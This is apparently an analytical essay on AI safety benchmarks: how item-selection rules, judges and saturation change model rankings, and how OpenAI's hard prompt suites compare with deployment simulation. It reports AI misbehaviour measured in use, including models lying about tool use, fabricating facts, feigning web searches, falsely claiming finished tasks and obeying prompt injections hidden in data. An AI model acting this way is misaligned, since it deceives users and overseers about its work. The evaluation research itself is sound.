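Even a wide gap on new models wouldn't show that the suite measures safety well. Suppose model A fails 60 of 1,000 items and model B fails 140, including 50 of the items that A fails. Their failure rates are 6% and 14%, a gap of 8 points. If the suite keeps only the 100 items where they disagree, A fails 10% and B fails 90%, a gap of 80 points. B still ranks as less safe, but the gap is now ten times as large as it was on the full set.

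The gap could also partly reflect how well models read images, or how the judge treats borderline responses. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), changing only the wording of a judge's instructions moved the measured rate of harmful responses by 39.6 points on HarmBench's copyright items. A rule that rewards disagreement might well favour such items, because small differences between responses can change the verdict. Validating the suite would require outside evidence, such as a check of whether its lowest-scoring models also fail most often in a random sample of real conversations. Zhu and colleagues report no such check.

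Zhu and colleagues' experiment with MLLMGuard, an older suite, suggests how choosing items to separate models can hide common failures. Replacing the lowest-scoring 20% of its items increased the average distance between scores and their mean from 6.7 to 9.4 points, but the average attack success rate fell from 34.3% to 32.4%. They explain that the old suite had many harmful items that did little to separate the models. Replacing such items improves the ranking but makes failures look less frequent.

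### Selecting for successful attacks

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) compared four selection rules on one pool of prompts in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They started with 200 harmful goals from HarmBench and used existing jailbreak methods to produce many prompts for each. They ran these prompts on four small open models, the development models, to find out which worked. They then used each rule to select 500 prompts and tested the resulting suites on ten other models.

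The first of the four rules chose prompts at random. The second chose those that had succeeded on the most development models. The third went through the goals in turn and chose the best remaining prompt for each. The fourth combined the second and third by choosing one prompt per goal and then filling the suite with the most successful of the rest. The table gives the results for single-message prompts. Two models count as separated if the 95% confidence intervals for their attack success rates don't overlap.

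| Selection rule | Average attack success rate | Pairs of models separated | Goals included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 39 of 45 | 95% |
| Most successful prompts | 81.8% | 32 of 45 | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each goal | 73.3% | 38 of 45 | 100% |
| Combined | 80.3% | 34 of 45 | 100% |

Selecting the most successful prompts raised the average attack success rate by 29 points and removed 45 of the 200 goals from the suite. It separated fewer models than random selection did, because models' scores differ less when most prompts work on most models. So a developer looking for failures and a buyer comparing models would choose different suites from the same pool.

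That trade-off didn't appear in longer conversations, where random selection separated 31 of the 45 pairs, choosing the most successful prompts separated 32, and the combined rule separated 36. A rule's effect evidently depends on the pool, so testers should measure it for each suite.

The ten test models played no part in the selection, so luck on the development models can't explain the high success rates. Zhang and colleagues also checked for a family penalty by rebuilding the suite without the Llama or the Gemma development models. Attack success rates for four related test models fell by between 0.2 and 1.6 points, and only one changed rank, by one place. This is reassuring, although three of the four already had success rates of at least 90%, which left little room for a penalty to show.

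The ranking was also fairly stable when they rebuilt the suite in other ways. They measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. A new suite with none of the original prompts gave a tau of 0.82, so 4 of the 45 pairs swapped places. All these suites used the rule that favours the most successful prompts. The paper doesn't compare the models' order across the four rules.

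AutoBencher is software that searches for topics instead of choosing from a fixed pool. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, had one language model propose topics and write questions about them. Another model answered the questions, and its results guided the next round of proposals. For capability tests, the software chose the topic with the highest value of:

J = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

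Difficulty is the best model's error rate, and separability is the average distance of the models' scores from their mean. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual scores and the scores predicted from older tests. The objective therefore rewards rankings that differ from those predicted from older tests.

The software found topics that produced surprising rankings. The rank correlation between its tests and older tests was 27% lower than for human-built tests. Google's Gemini Pro, which ranked about sixth in economics on the older tests, came sixteenth on questions about Fordism. The model may have a gap in its knowledge there. But the software chose from about 40 proposed topics partly because their rankings were surprising, so the result is weak evidence that the older ranking was wrong. It is better evidence that the choice of topics can greatly change a model's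 rank.

Li and colleagues wrote a larger set of questions on the winning topic, which guards against choosing it because of a few lucky questions. But they ranked the same models they had used to choose the topic. Jailbreak Distillation used separate models for testing, which is a stronger check on whether the results will carry over to other models.

For safety tests, AutoBencher maximises the average attack success rate among topics judged harmful, without including novelty or separability in its objective. The resulting suite had an attack success rate of 38%, compared with 28% on HarmBench and 8% on XSTest, another safety suite. Human reviewers agreed that 98.4% of its requests were harmful, so the higher rate wasn't mainly due to harmless items.

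For the capability tests in history, economics and science, a topic qualified only if its Wikipedia article had more than 500,000 views, which is a rough measure of public interest. But the safety objective has no term for how often people make a request or how much harm an answer would do. A success rate of 38% can help a developer find weak categories, but it doesn't estimate how often users will receive harmful answers.

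### Twelve models on four agent benchmarks

Safety rankings also differ for reasons other than selection rules. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested twelve models on four benchmarks for agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target.

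The table gives the unsafe scores of five of the models. API limits prevented Llama 4 Maverick from completing AgentHarm.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

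Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the twelve models on two benchmarks and the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured agreement among the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), which corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of rankings. No pair of benchmarks was significantly correlated after correction for six comparisons. The strongest correlation was −0.53, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench.

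AgentDojo and the other benchmarks probably disagree partly because they measure different risks. A model that refuses to help criminals may still be easy to deceive with a hidden instruction, so a buyer should expect separate scores for the two. The models ranked similarly across four simulated workplaces within AgentDojo, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92, so random error alone can't explain the disagreement.

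The lack of significant agreement is weak evidence that the benchmarks really disagree, because the samples were small and many models tied. Li and colleagues ran only 50 AgentHarm tasks per model, so a score of 4% means two failures and has a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 13%. On InjecAgent, ten models had no failures at all. The calculation of W left out Llama 4 Maverick because it was missing a score, so a single failure by Grok was the only difference between the remaining models on InjecAgent.

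Judging is another possible cause. GPT-5.4 judged the AgentHarm responses and also tied for the best score on that benchmark. But judges alone don't usually change a ranking this much. When *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* compared 12 versions of a judge's instructions on six models, the average tau was 0.89, and the models that changed places were mostly in the middle of the ranking.

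Three models from different developers all scored 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent, which tests for the same kind of attack. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% scores to highly capable agents following all instructions, including malicious ones, and point to the consistent results across workplaces. But a scoring error that affected every workplace would also produce consistent results. If the software had recorded successes as failures, for example, these three models would be the safest on AgentDojo and Grok the least safe, and the correlation with ODCV-Bench would be +0.53. Reading a few dozen transcripts would show whether the scoring was wrong.

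Item selection may also have contributed to the disagreement. For InjecAgent, Li and colleagues took the first 25 cases of each of two types and used a stronger version of the attack because the ordinary one produced almost no failures. But they didn't vary the selection while holding the risk, sample size and judge constant, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have applied rules with different aims to one pool of safety items and reported how the models' ranks change. Jailbreak Distillation comes close, but it compares only the average score and the separation between models under each rule. Spagliardi and colleagues compared rankings from several rules within AIR-Bench, but judged each rule by how well it reproduced the full benchmark's ranking. None of those rules was designed to find failures or to match real use.

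Researchers could run much of the missing study on the responses that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have already collected. They could use half of the models to select three suites of the same size, one chosen for separation, one for failures and one at random. Comparing the suites on the other half would show how much each rule changes the ranking and the average failure rate, although only data from real use could show which suite best estimates deployment risk. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026), which proposes a method for shortening benchmarks, warns that someone could adjust the selection settings afterwards to favour a particular model. It recommends fixing and publishing the settings before testing any model, which would be sensible here too.

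## What developers do when a safety test stops separating models

By 2025, OpenAI's recent models nearly always passed its old safety suite, so the company built a harder one and briefly published scores on both. Its later system cards record what happened to the harder suite over the following year. They are an example from one developer and don't show how developers usually handle such a replacement.

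OpenAI's old suite, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, was a set of requests for things its policies forbid, such as hateful content and advice on crime. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the new model scored 100% in six of the eight categories and at least 98.8% in the other two. OpenAI wrote that the suite was no longer useful for measuring incremental change and that the company would soon stop publishing the results.

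The new suite, Production Benchmarks, consists of multi-turn conversations. On both suites, a language model judges the responses, and the score is the share that don't break the relevant policy. ChatGPT agent and an earlier model, o3, did about equally well on the old suite, but ChatGPT agent scored higher in all 11 categories of the new one, by 7.7 points on average.

### Four models on both suites

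A few weeks later, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gave four models' scores on both suites. The table shows each model's unweighted average across the categories in each suite, along with its scores on one category that appears in both, requests for help with violent wrongdoing.

| Model | Standard, average | Production, average | Standard, violent wrongdoing | Production, violent wrongdoing |
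|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.4% | 88.2% | 100% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 81.2% | 100% | 63.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.7% | 82.6% | 100% | 84.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0% | 84.8% | 100% | 74.4% |

The models' average scores spanned 1.4 points on the old suite and 7.0 points on the new one. For violent wrongdoing, the spread grew from 0 to 21 points. GPT-4o also dropped from second place to last, and gpt-oss-20b rose from last to second.

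The old order is weak evidence, because it depends on fractions of a point and OpenAI doesn't give the number of items. The new order may reflect a real difference, since GPT-4o is the only one of the four models that doesn't reason before it answers, but it may also reflect how OpenAI chose the conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that it had built the suite around cases that its existing models handled badly, but it didn't name those models. It released the two gpt-oss models, which took the top two places, after building the suite, so it probably used few or none of their failures. If many of the failures came from GPT-4o, its low rank would partly reflect the penalty that Phang and colleagues found for reference models.

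### How OpenAI's description changed

In July 2025, OpenAI described the new conversations as "representative of production data", meaning the messages that users send, but also as deliberately more challenging. A test conversation can resemble real ones in length and style and still be far more likely to cause a failure. A model that fails 20% of the benchmark would therefore not necessarily fail in 20% of real conversations with users, though readers could easily have concluded that it would.

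OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, removed most of the ambiguity by explaining that OpenAI had built the suite around cases in which its models "were not yet giving ideal responses", and that the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic". In November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) also changed the original phrase, saying that the conversations represented "challenging examples from production data". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeated both statements. The conversations may not have changed much, since the October explanation covered the existing categories as well as two new ones.

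OpenAI now attaches similar warnings to other tests. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports two tests of its voice models. One uses recordings from users who agreed to share them, and OpenAI calls this test "not prevalence weighted". For the other, OpenAI generated difficult and rare cases from its safety policies and converted them to speech. It warns that the scores on this second test are "not a guide to safety performance across all production traffic". OpenAI says much the same about the prompts it used to test its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0.

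The two voice tests gave different results for emotional reliance, which means unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. On the recordings, GPT-Live-1 scored 82% and the model it replaced scored 88%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 scored 91% and the older model scored 72%. OpenAI suggests that synthetic prompts present clear risks, while real conversations are more ambiguous and have longer histories. Synthetic prompts can cover risky situations that rarely appear in recordings, but a developer that relied on them alone would have seen a large improvement that did not appear on the recordings.

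### More sensitivity to small changes

A harder suite needs far fewer items to detect a relative improvement. By Kaur's method, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10% takes about 155 prompts per model, compared with thousands for a fall from 1% to 0.5%. A developer comparing versions every week has good reason to prefer the harder suite if it wants to measure progress on hard conversations. OpenAI gave this reason in August 2026, saying it chose difficult prompts for its tests of factual errors to provide "a sensitive research signal over time" and not to measure prevalence.

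The extra sensitivity may not last long. Requests for help with nonviolent wrongdoing were the hardest category of Production Benchmarks in August 2025, when the four models scored between 57% and 69%. In the GPT-5.6 card, eleven months later, all seven models scored between 98.7% and 100%, so the category no longer separated them. Part of this rise probably came from changes to the test or to models that kept the same name, because GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 86% in its own card and 99% in the later one.

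Tests that use automated attacks can saturate even faster. In early August 2026, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, to the GPT-5.6 card. By early September, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of GPT-Red's attempts to override its higher-priority instructions, and OpenAI described this test as saturated too.

When scores in most categories are near the maximum, the remaining categories largely decide the ranking. In the GPT-5.6 card, scores on gore ranged from 58.5% to 87.7%, the widest range of the eight categories. GPT-5.6 Terra ranks fifth of the seven models on a simple average of all eight categories, but first without gore. OpenAI defines gore narrowly as graphic or gratuitously gory content and tests help with violence separately. Gore is therefore probably one of the less harmful categories in the suite, and the average ranks models mainly by a failure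 that contributes little to deployment risk.

### Scores that no longer form a series

Developers make safety harder to track over time when they replace a test suite, or when they change one without announcing it and keep its name. OpenAI published scores for the August 15 version of GPT-5 Instant in late October 2025 and again sixteen days later. The score for emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 68.8%, and the score for personal data from 87.6% to 96.6%. Both sets of scores were for the model version with the same date, so the most likely explanation is a change in the items, the judge or the policy. OpenAI had warned that the emotional-reliance test was new and might change.

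The same version appeared to become much less safe on StrongReject, a test that adds known jailbreaks to harmful requests. It scored between 92.6% and 96.7% in October, depending on the category, and 68.3% overall in November. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from December, gives a probable explanation. OpenAI had removed the StrongReject items that all its models consistently passed, because the full test was highly saturated. The update doesn't say when OpenAI first removed them.

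Removing items that every model passes multiplies every model's failure rate by the same factor. If half the items are removed, all the rates double. On a simple average of the October categories, the August version's failure rate rose about sixfold in November and the October version's rose about fivefold. Removing roughly four-fifths of the items would cause increases of about this size. A reader could undo the effect by multiplying each new failure rate by the share of items that remained, but OpenAI didn't publish that share.

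OpenAI partly makes up for these breaks by rerunning older models on the current suite. The GPT-5.6 table goes back to GPT-5.1, and OpenAI advises readers not to compare its scores with those in other cards, because policies, judges and datasets change. Even when OpenAI said it had only renamed a category, from "violence" to "gore", the score for GPT-5.1 Thinking went from 93% to 80%. The model itself may also have changed, because OpenAI uses the latest version of each older model.

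### Reading an absolute failure rate

The old suite never estimated deployment risk, since its items weren't weighted by prevalence or severity. Its scores were still fairly easy to interpret, as they meant that models almost never complied with straightforward requests for forbidden content. A score of 88% on Production Benchmarks is harder to interpret because it depends on how difficult OpenAI made the conversations. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5.2% of the Production Benchmarks items on sexual content, while OpenAI's simulation of ordinary traffic predicted such failures in about 0.07% of responses. OpenAI also runs Production Benchmarks without the filters that protect users in the product.

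One of OpenAI's bias tests measures whether a model's answers reflect harmful gender stereotypes when the user gives a typically male or female name. It contains more than 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o mini. OpenAI describes these prompts as ten times more difficult than ordinary traffic, so it reports a tenth of the measured rate to try to estimate a realistic one.

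The results for the four models give a reason to doubt a fixed factor. On average, gpt-oss-20b failed about 8 times as often on Production Benchmarks as on the Standard evaluation, while gpt-oss-120b failed about 21 times as often. Neither suite represents ordinary traffic, and their categories differ somewhat. Still, if the ratio between an easy suite and a hard one varies this much by model, a factor that is right for GPT-4o mini may be wrong for its successors.

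### Safer models or familiar items

A model can also score close to the maximum because its developer trained it on similar items. OpenAI reported a case involving prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in the data an AI agent reads. GPT-5.2 scored close to the maximum on two tests of this attack, one of which placed attacks in simulated email services. OpenAI disclosed that both tests came from the same data as its training examples, and therefore didn't show how well the model would resist new attacks.

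The GPT-5.6 card compares several models on a test with attacks hidden in connected services, probably an updated form of the email test. It also compares them on stronger attacks hidden in search results and other tools. The table shows how often each model resisted these attacks.

| Model | Connected services | Search and other tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.1% | 56.8% |
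| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures fell by 92% on the first test but only 25% on the second. Much of this gap could be due to familiarity with the first test or to the stronger attacks in the second. Later gains on both tests suggest that the models did become more robust.

A developer can distinguish between the two explanations by testing with new attacks that are about as hard as the old ones. OpenAI did part of this for GPT-6 Astra. It built a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of them from an attacking model that it hadn't used to generate training data. If Astra did equally well on both halves, familiarity with one attacker's style would be less likely to explain its score. The comparison with older models is less fair because the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat those models. OpenAI acknowledges that the older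 models' lower scores are expected.

OpenAI hasn't reported training on items from the Standard evaluation. The four models' lower scores on Production Benchmarks don't establish whether it did, because the new conversations were also longer and harder. OpenAI could test this by writing new single requests to the old specification. If models passed those as often as the old ones, the old suite's high scores would be good evidence of safe behaviour on plain requests.

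### Keeping an old test as a regression check

Developers can still use a saturated test to detect when a later model is worse. They call this a regression check, and it needs items the model is expected to pass. In the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 100% on extremism. A developer that wanted only categories that separated models might have dropped extremism at that point. The next model in the table, GPT-5.5, scored 92.5%, and none of the three GPT-5.6 models scored 100%.

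The evidence for a decline is suggestive but not strong. The reported scores are consistent with a set of 53 items, where 92.5% would mean four failures. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as four failures versus none about one time in eight. A perfect score on 53 items is also compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%, so a regression suite should be much larger.

Running such a suite costs little when software does the judging; Spagliardi and colleagues' bills were small. A developer can also stop publishing an old test and still run it internally. OpenAI announced that it would stop publishing the Standard evaluation, but it may still run it internally. It also dropped its two older prompt-injection tests from the GPT-6 Astra card because recent models had saturated them. It does check each new model against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, and reports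 doing so for Astra.

By contrast, OpenAI kept publishing scores on HealthBench, its test of health conversations, alongside those on a newer test. It wrote in the GPT-5.6 card that frontier models were approaching a "noise ceiling" on HealthBench, meaning that further gains would be hard to distinguish from noise. It recommended the newer test, HealthBench Professional, for clinical uses because gains on it had been better at predicting gains on other tests that OpenAI had held back. Because OpenAI published both, readers can see that scores rose from 46.2 for GPT-5 to 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the newer test and fell only slightly on the older one, from 57.7 to 57.0.

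A developer checking for safety regressions should keep the same items and judge. A saturated suite produces so few failures that people can read them all. When GPT-5.2 did poorly on images related to self-harm, OpenAI examined the failures by hand and found that the judge had flagged safe responses. OpenAI concluded that the model met its release requirements and that the judge needed fixing.

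## Whether difficult prompts forecast failures in real use

Unlike outsiders, OpenAI can check whether a model that does worse on difficult prompts also does worse with its users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reported how well the company's hard tests, the Production Benchmarks (called "Challenging Prompts" in the study), had forecast failures in ChatGPT. The researchers compared these tests with deployment simulation, their own method, which replays ordinary conversations with the new model.

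Both methods use real messages from ChatGPT users. OpenAI chose the Challenging Prompts because earlier models had failed on them, while the simulation draws conversations at random. The study is therefore close to an experiment on selection rules, although the two tests also differ in size and in how the researchers turned results into forecasts.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The researchers take a random sample of GPT-5.2's recent conversations and cut each one off after a user's message. GPT-5.4 writes the next response, and a grader (GPT-5 Thinking, with written instructions for each kind of failure) grades only that response. If the grader flags 25 responses per 100,000 as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on GPT-5.4's real conversations and compare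 the resulting rate with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour it tracked, eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

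The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

Replayed conversations also give a model few clues that it is in a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional benchmarks. Having few clues probably doesn't explain any difference between the two forecasts, since the Challenging Prompts come from real traffic too.

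### Whether failures rose or fell

The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. With Challenging Prompts, the researchers forecast that a failure would become more common if the new model failed on more of them than its predecessor did. Those prompts cover only nine of the harmful-content categories, so three releases gave 27 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Number | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
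|---|---|---|---|
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Rate changed less | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| All except extremism | 24 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 only | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Williams and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the simulation was right 92% of the time and Challenging Prompts was right 54% of the time. Large changes matter most to a developer, and the direction of a small change may be mostly due to chance. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, and none of the study's registered hypotheses used the 1.5-fold threshold.

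Extremism accounts for three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts got wrong. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test forecast no change. Counting these as misses is fair, because a developer relying on the prompts would have had no warning that extremist responses would become 5.6 times as common with GPT-5.4. The misses were caused by saturation, though, which harder extremism prompts might have avoided. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of the 10 large changes right and Challenging Prompts got 7 right.

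For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts, the simulation and Challenging Prompts each got seven of nine changes right. The simulation got all four large changes right, and Challenging Prompts got two. These are too few cases to settle which method is better. The evidence suggests that difficult prompts give some information about the direction of change, and that they are least reliable where a model passes all of them.

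### How often failures would happen

Forecasting a rate from difficult prompts requires a conversion, because nobody expects users to meet failures as often as the test does. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line to the results of the three earlier models:

log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

If α is 1, a model that fails twice as often on the prompts also fails twice as often in use. Three models are barely enough to fit such a line. As a second baseline, the researchers assumed that GPT-5.4 would fail at the same rate as GPT-5.2. The table gives failures per 100,000 responses.

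| Category | Actual, GPT-5.4 | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | Unchanged from GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Graphic violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
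| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The simulation's forecast was closer than the one from Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories. To test the difference, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If a forecast gives a probability p of failure, and K of N responses fail, the score is:

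−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The simulation had a lower average score, which is better (p = 0.0469). There are 512 ways to assign a plus or minus sign to the nine differences, and the p-value is the fraction of these, 24 of 512, that favour the simulation at least as strongly as the actual result did.

The result is weaker than its p-value suggests. After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found a mistake in the forecasts from Challenging Prompts. Correcting it improved those forecasts and reduced the simulation's lead from eight categories to six. They therefore say the result should not count as confirmatory. The first set of forecasts, from before the release, had shown no significant difference (p = 0.13).

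Nearly all of the simulation's advantage comes from three categories in which the hard prompts forecast poorly. In nonviolent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt, whereas GPT-5.2 had failed 7.7% of them. The fitted line therefore forecast that such failures would almost disappear in real use, but they fell only slightly, from 13.2 to 11.4. In extremism, no earlier model had failed any hard prompts, so the line could reflect only differences in how many prompts each model had received.

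Sexual content is the most troubling of the three, because saturation doesn't explain it. Ranking the three earlier models by these prompts would have put them in exactly the wrong order for real use. GPT-5.2 failed the fewest prompts (3.9%) but had the highest rate in use (88.7), while GPT-5.1 failed the most (6.6%) and had the lowest rate (53.0). The fitted line therefore sloped downwards, so the method forecast a low rate in use for GPT-5.4, which failed 6.7% of the prompts, but its actual rate was the highest of the four.

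In five of the nine categories, the forecasts from Challenging Prompts were also worse than assuming no change, and they were worse overall on the study's own score. A better conversion might improve them, though the relationship between the prompts and ordinary use seems to differ by category.

### When assuming no change works as well

The simulation didn't clearly beat the assumption of no change either. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study found no support for its main hypothesis (p = 0.6567). The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but this comparison favors it because assuming no change is always wrong by at least that much there. It was closer in only 3 of the other 9.

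Three categories largely determined the overall result. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools 198 times per 100,000 responses, compared with 65 for GPT-5.2. The actual figure was 207, so the simulation predicted the threefold rise well. But it also forecast that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts about half as often as GPT-5.2, and that rate rose instead.

The simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation forecast a decrease when the rate actually rose. Some forecasts from Challenging Prompts were comparably bad. For example, the extremism forecast was too low by a factor of at least 30.

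Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to find the cause of such errors. The model and the messages were the same, so any gap between the replayed and real rates must come mainly from the simulated environment. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that their software for generating responses differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have fixed this.

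Agents that edit files or browse the web are harder to replay because the files and websites change. For about 120,000 coding sessions inside OpenAI, the researchers used one model to simulate the tools' responses. A second model was given pairs of real and simulated sessions and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, records of past tool use and read-only network services. Guessing would give 50%, but the result shows only that the simulated sessions look realistic to a model.

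Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts. Much of this correlation arises because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that assume no change.

### Whose conversations and whose grader

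The study involves four models from one company, whose researchers tested their own method on data that nobody else can see. They did register their forecasts publicly and corrected two errors that had favoured the simulation. Still, the 27 comparisons of direction are much less informative than 27 independent trials, because one change in training can change the results in several categories at once.

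The same grader produced the forecasts and the outcomes, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that the rate is right. If the grader missed half of all hateful responses both times, the forecast would still look accurate, but the true rate would be twice as high. Grading some categories also requires reading the model's private reasoning, and a future model's reasoning might not reveal its intentions.

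The conversations also do not represent everyone who uses OpenAI's models. They come from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that connects to the models directly, such as an assistant that a hospital builds on GPT-5.4.

Even within ChatGPT, the failure rate changes over time. In a typical category, it varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions during a deployment may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the most recent conversations, which seems sensible, but a forecast for the first month could still be wrong by the third.

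These rates also leave out severity, so they are not yet estimates of deployment risk.

### Why rare, severe failures still need stress tests

Random conversations reveal little about failures that almost never happen. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest failure rate that can be measured this way at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would probably not include.

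The researchers therefore want developers to keep red teaming and other targeted tests alongside the simulation. They also suggest oversampling conversations where failure is likely and then correcting for the bias, as in importance sampling. But reweighting old conversations can't cover uses that nobody has tried. A model with a new ability may attract people who want to misuse it, and their requests won't appear in conversations with the previous model.

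This is a strong argument for choosing some items for their difficulty, as long as nobody reads the result as a failure rate. Most failures in the study's table are frequent enough to measure directly, so developers have little reason to infer their rates from hard prompts. One reproducible case of a model helping with nerve agents is still useful to know about.

OpenAI currently follows this division. Its GPT-5.6 system card includes both simulated forecasts and results on difficult prompts, and its *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists fixed tests, deployment simulation and adversarial auditing as separate methods.

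### Public conversations for outside testers

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay conversations from the WildChat dataset. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations, with users' consent, between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations.

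The resulting failure rates differed from those in ChatGPT by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would do better in a category were right 63.9% of the time. This is clearly better than chance (p = 0.0025), but a buyer who relied on these predictions would still favor the wrong model in more than a third of comparisons.

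Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Within each category, they ranked the models by failure rate on WildChat and by failure rate in ChatGPT. The average rank correlation was 0.57 over 18 categories. The same calculation for Challenging Prompts, using the published rates of four models in the eight categories where any of them failed, gives about 0.35. With so few models, the difference could easily be chance, and the categories aren't the same. Still, chats from 2023 may rank these models as well as prompts that OpenAI selected from its own recent traffic.

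Individual forecasts from WildChat can be far off. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of them were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. The forecasts were least accurate for six categories related to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task. According to the post, errors in those categories were about 37 times those in other categories. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold given for the eight categories of misalignment, which include these six. Whatever the size of the gap, it is plausible that forecasts were worse for agents' work, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools.

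They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking classifying each response as misaligned or not. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios meant to provoke serious misbehaviour. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models, so a stress test and a sample of ordinary conversations can rank models almost identically.

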